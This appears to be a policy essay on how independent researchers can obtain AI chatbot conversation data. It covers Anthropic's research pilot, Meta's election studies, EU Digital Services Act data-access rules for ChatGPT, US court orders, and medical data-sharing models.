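Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave outside researchers a lot of freedom over their conclusions but much less over the earlier stages of the research. Anthropic picked Stanford, Oxford and METR because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first version. This is a sensible way to start, but a critic with no contacts at the company couldn't have taken part. Anthropic now invites any interested researcher to fill in a form, but it didn't explain in its announcement how it would choose among them.

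The groups wrote their own proposals. Anthropic's staff then revised the questions with them over several rounds, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic says its advice was technical and that it didn't steer anyone towards flattering results. Readers could check this if Anthropic published the first and last versions of each proposal, along with any proposals it turns down in future.

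METR's proposal resembled research that Anthropic's economists were already doing, so Anthropic put the two teams in touch. The company says this improved both projects. But METR's study is now a weaker check on Anthropic's, because teams that discuss their work can come to share the same mistakes.

Anthropic drew all the samples on its own servers and left out business and API customers, so the pilot covers only people with personal accounts. The groups could not confirm that the draw was random. An outside auditor could do that by checking the selection program and watching it run, without reading any conversations.

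When Anthropic altered or removed clusters before sharing the results, it told the groups which ones and briefly explained why. Its Societal Impacts team, which does this kind of research itself, made the final decision on what to share. That team is probably more sympathetic to researchers than a legal department would be, but its members are still Anthropic employees.

The contracts let Anthropic review four things, two of which, confidential information and accuracy, could be interpreted broadly. A company might treat the date of an unannounced change to its chatbot as confidential, even though a study of change over time needs that date. It might also call a finding inaccurate because it disagrees with the researchers' definition of sycophancy. Anthropic reports using its right to check accuracy only to correct descriptions of its tool. The appendix describes the contracts but doesn't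 reproduce them, so readers can't tell who would settle a dispute.

Anthropic's promise that partners may publish inconvenient findings hasn't had a hard test yet. Stanford's finding of friction in about half of conversations is probably the most awkward result so far, and Anthropic's announcement describes that friction as often productive.

Anthropic paid for one full run on Claude data per group, and each group had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft. Outsiders can redo that analysis from the outputs Anthropic published, but not the steps that produced those outputs.

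### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta ran a larger partnership around the 2020 US election. Joshua Tucker, who later argued for collecting chatbot conversations from users, and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin led the outside academics. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had final say over the papers' text. Meta's staff ran the analyses on users' data.

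Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's official independent observer. He thought the research was rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. The academics could ask only about data they knew existed, and Meta's staff knew far more than they did about what data the company had.

In one experiment, Meta gave some users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by its algorithm. Those users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that the algorithm was limiting misinformation. But Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm because of the election, and the paper on the experiment didn't mention this. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) report in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that a reanalysis found the research had therefore made Meta's platforms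 look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. They call the reanalysis independent, although one of them, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, also worked on it.

The experiment's result may still be correct for the weeks it covered. The problem was applying it to ordinary weeks, and readers couldn't see this without a record of what Meta had changed. METR's before-and-after comparison has the same weakness. If Anthropic changed something else about Claude Code around the time of the release, METR would have to rely on the company to mention it.

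### Working without a partnership

Researchers can test a company's chatbot as customers without asking for permission, but they have to accept the terms of service, and someone has to pay for the messages. Testing the product rather than the API may require sending thousands of messages through the chat interface, and companies' terms commonly forbid automating this. The company's software can also flag a test that involves suicide or delusions as misuse. If the company suspends the account halfway through a month-long test, the researchers lose both their access and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

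Some researchers also fear lawsuits. Pierri and colleagues, several of whom took part in meetings between researchers and large online platforms, report that some platforms alluded to possible legal action. X had already sued a group that tracked hate speech on its site, and lost in March 2024. A university with a small legal team may drop a project that it could probably defend in court.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, now a co-leader of the AI Observatory, and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour" for people who do safety research in good faith and report problems responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts. To decide whose accounts to protect, companies might let universities vouch for researchers. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

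The measures companies have adopted since then mostly concern security. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited researchers to find "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward schemes for other companies, published standard wording that a company can use to authorise good-faith testing of its AI systems. These measures help someone who has found a flaw in a filter, but they are less useful to someone who wants to send 20,000 ordinary messages to measure how often a chatbot flatters people, because that person has no single flaw to report.

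### What EU law gives researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes some of these decisions away from the company. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, explains that ChatGPT was given this label because the law has no category for very large AI services and ChatGPT now includes search.

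The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027", so in early December 2026 researchers can't yet use these rules to get data from OpenAI. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of November, and The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) gave it as the end of December.

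OpenAI will then have to assess the risks of its service every year and before launching features likely to affect those risks seriously, according to Slaughter and May (2026). It will also have to pay for independent audits. For outside researchers, the most important rule is Article 40(4), which covers data that isn't public. A request for ChatGPT data would go through these steps.

1. A researcher applies through an EU website, either to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to the regulator in their own country. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that a local regulator gives an initial opinion, but the regulator where the company is established decides. OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland.

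2. The Irish regulator decides whether to make the applicant a "vetted researcher". Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they need the data and can keep them safe. Under Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, they must also study systemic risks in the EU and publish their results free of charge.

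3. If the application passes, the regulator sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" for the data.

4. OpenAI can hand over the data, ask the regulator to amend the request, or challenge it in court. It can ask for an amendment if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A legal guide on Mondaq also lists mediation as a possible step.

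5. The regulator monitors how the researcher uses the data, and can withdraw access.

Research on the example claim could qualify, because the systemic risks in the law include harm to mental well-being and to minors. Researchers could ask for linked conversations, and the regulator could require them to work in a secure research environment. They could also ask for the results of A/B tests that OpenAI has already run. But Article 40(4) covers only data that exist, so researchers couldn't use it to make OpenAI run a new trial.

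The company would still know more than the researchers about what data it has. Someone who has never heard of ChatGPT's safety summaries, for example, wouldn't think to ask for them. The EU's detailed rules address this by making companies publish an overview of their data. How much this helps will depend on how specific the overview is.

Article 40(12) gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data that anyone can see on a service. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) tells them to apply directly to the company. The right works well for social media, where millions of posts are public, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. It might cover conversations that users have shared publicly, but it's less clear whether it covers the answers ChatGPT gives to anyone who asks. If it does, researchers might be able to run large automated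 tests even if the terms of service prohibit them.

### Chats that don't search the web

Nobody has yet settled whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, pointed out that the European Commission had still not published its decision on 2 September. The press release calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says the Commission can investigate the functions behind it and "any related system".

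Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think ChatGPT's ordinary chat function could count as a related system, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. They also mention a less encouraging precedent, the Commission's designation of Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT resembles a search engine even when it answers from memory, because it learned from much of the web and meets the same need for information. But the law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and a model answering from memory doesn't search any. On their reading, almost any chatbot trained on web text would count. They acknowledge that the rule for counting a search engine's users refers to indexed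 information, which fits answers from memory poorly.

Which conversations researchers can get matters a great deal for the example claim. A user who spends a night telling ChatGPT about a conspiracy at work may never cause it to search. If researchers could get only the replies that used search, they would see many questions about train times and few of the conversations that worry people most. Access to every conversation with at least one search would be much better, since many long conversations probably include one, but it would still leave out some of the most personal conversations.

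The designation also covers only ChatGPT. Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they have enough users. Until then, a vetted researcher can't use Article 40 to compare ChatGPT with Claude.

### How earlier requests fared

Researchers have used the right to public data for longer, with mixed results. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* describes a first year of inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data. According to Bruns, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Some companies also ask applicants for information that the law doesn't require.

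Authorities as well as companies obstructed access. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (2025) found that the responsible authorities repeatedly delayed it in 2024. One refused to consider requests that weren't in its national language.

Researchers have had some success in court. In February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International data on the reach of posts about Hungary's election (Reuters, *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* explains that under the ruling, researchers can enforce a right to access public data in the country where they are based, so a German university wouldn't have to sue in Ireland.

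Researchers have been able to request non-public data only since 28 October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data that day, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how such requests should work. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team hadn't proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests. Since such a well-prepared team failed on so many points, newcomers should probably expect to apply more than once.

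Researchers had made almost 50 requests for data by 20 May 2026, and none had received any, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The Commission and national regulators had met the companies the day before to prepare for the first formal requests. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch describes only requesting data, although Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that it was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries.

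The TikTok decision took about 80 working days, the period the rules allow. A request for ChatGPT data made at the start of January 2027 might therefore get its first decision in late April, before OpenAI had raised any objections. Getting funding can take longer. Pierri and colleagues describe a circular problem in which researchers need data to win a grant, but need a grant to fund the months it takes to apply for data.

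The EU has required Google to share data more regularly with its competitors. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google must give rival search engines and AI chatbots daily search records, with users' approximate locations, for five years at cost-based prices. Google had wanted to remove more than 90 percent of unique queries. The case involves searches rather than conversations and doesn't help academics, but it shows that a regulator can require a company to supply detailed records continuously.

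### Courts and regulators in the United States

American courts can force a company to hand over far more conversations than any research partnership has provided. In November 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations for their copyright lawsuit. OpenAI objected that almost all the conversations had nothing to do with the case. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

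A random sample of that size would contain about 20,000 cases of a one-in-a-thousand behaviour. If someone labelled every case correctly, that would be enough to measure the behaviour's rate to within about 1.4 percent of its value. But the publishers' lawyers and experts may use the conversations only for the lawsuit, which is about copying, so they can't publish a study of flattery. The conversations also date from before GPT-5. Still, the order shows that OpenAI can prepare a very large set of full transcripts for outsiders to read under strict conditions.

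The Federal Trade Commission can demand information without suspecting a company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Their answers could reveal internal tests that no outside researcher knew to ask about. But the answers go to the agency, which decides what to publish and must protect trade secrets. An earlier inquiry of this kind, into social media and video services, began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. If a report on chatbots took as long, most people would have stopped using the products it described by the time it came out.

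### Two models from medicine

Sentinel and UK Biobank, two of the medical systems that the Center for Humane Technology cites as models, differ from the arrangements above mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the researchers | Who approves the questions | Who runs the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Meta's election studies | Meta chose the lead academics, who chose the others | The academics and Meta | Meta |
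| Article 40(4), for ChatGPT | The Irish regulator | The Irish regulator | The researchers |
| Sentinel | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA | Hospitals and insurers |
| UK Biobank | UK Biobank | UK Biobank | The researchers |

The hospitals and insurers in Sentinel arrange their patients' records in a common format. To find out whether a new drug already on sale causes strokes, the FDA's coordinating centre sends them all the same program. The program counts strokes among patients who started the drug and among similar patients who started an older one. Each organisation runs it on its own computers and returns the totals.

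A public body could send each AI company a program to run on its chatbot conversations. The program would count users' false statements and how many the chatbot accepted, by length of conversation. Every company would have to use the same classifier to identify these cases, since results from different classifiers wouldn't be comparable. Someone would also need to check the classifier's errors at every company.

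The hospitals and insurers that answer the FDA's questions through Sentinel don't make the drugs, but an AI company would be answering questions about its own product. A shared system of questions therefore wouldn't make the answers independent. The arrangement would also need a legal duty for the company to answer, and an auditor who could check that the program had run on all the relevant records.

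UK Biobank, a charity, avoids this conflict because it holds the data itself. Volunteers aged 40 to 69 joined between 2006 and 2010. They gave blood samples, answered questionnaires and let researchers follow their health records. Scientists anywhere can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest, and a drug company can't stop them from publishing a bad result about its product.

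A similar institution could hold donated chatbot histories and link them to questionnaires about loneliness or health. It would need years of funding and a secure place for researchers to work. The European Genome-phenome Archive, another of the Center's examples, shows how it could also manage data from many separate studies, each with its own consent terms.

Donors would still differ from other users. Only about 5.5 percent of the people UK Biobank invited took part, and they were healthier than average. A similar project for chatbot users would probably miss many people in crisis who do appear in the companies' records.

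The two models would work better together, because researchers could use donated histories to check the companies' answers. Suppose 2,000 people donate their ChatGPT histories and agree to let OpenAI report results for their accounts separately. OpenAI would run the program on all its users before learning who the donors were, then give the total for those 2,000. Researchers would run the same program on the donated copies. If OpenAI's figure was 6 percent and theirs was 10, they would know to look for missing records, deleted chats or a program that hadn't run properly. If the figures matched, they would have a better reason to trust OpenAI's total for everyone else.
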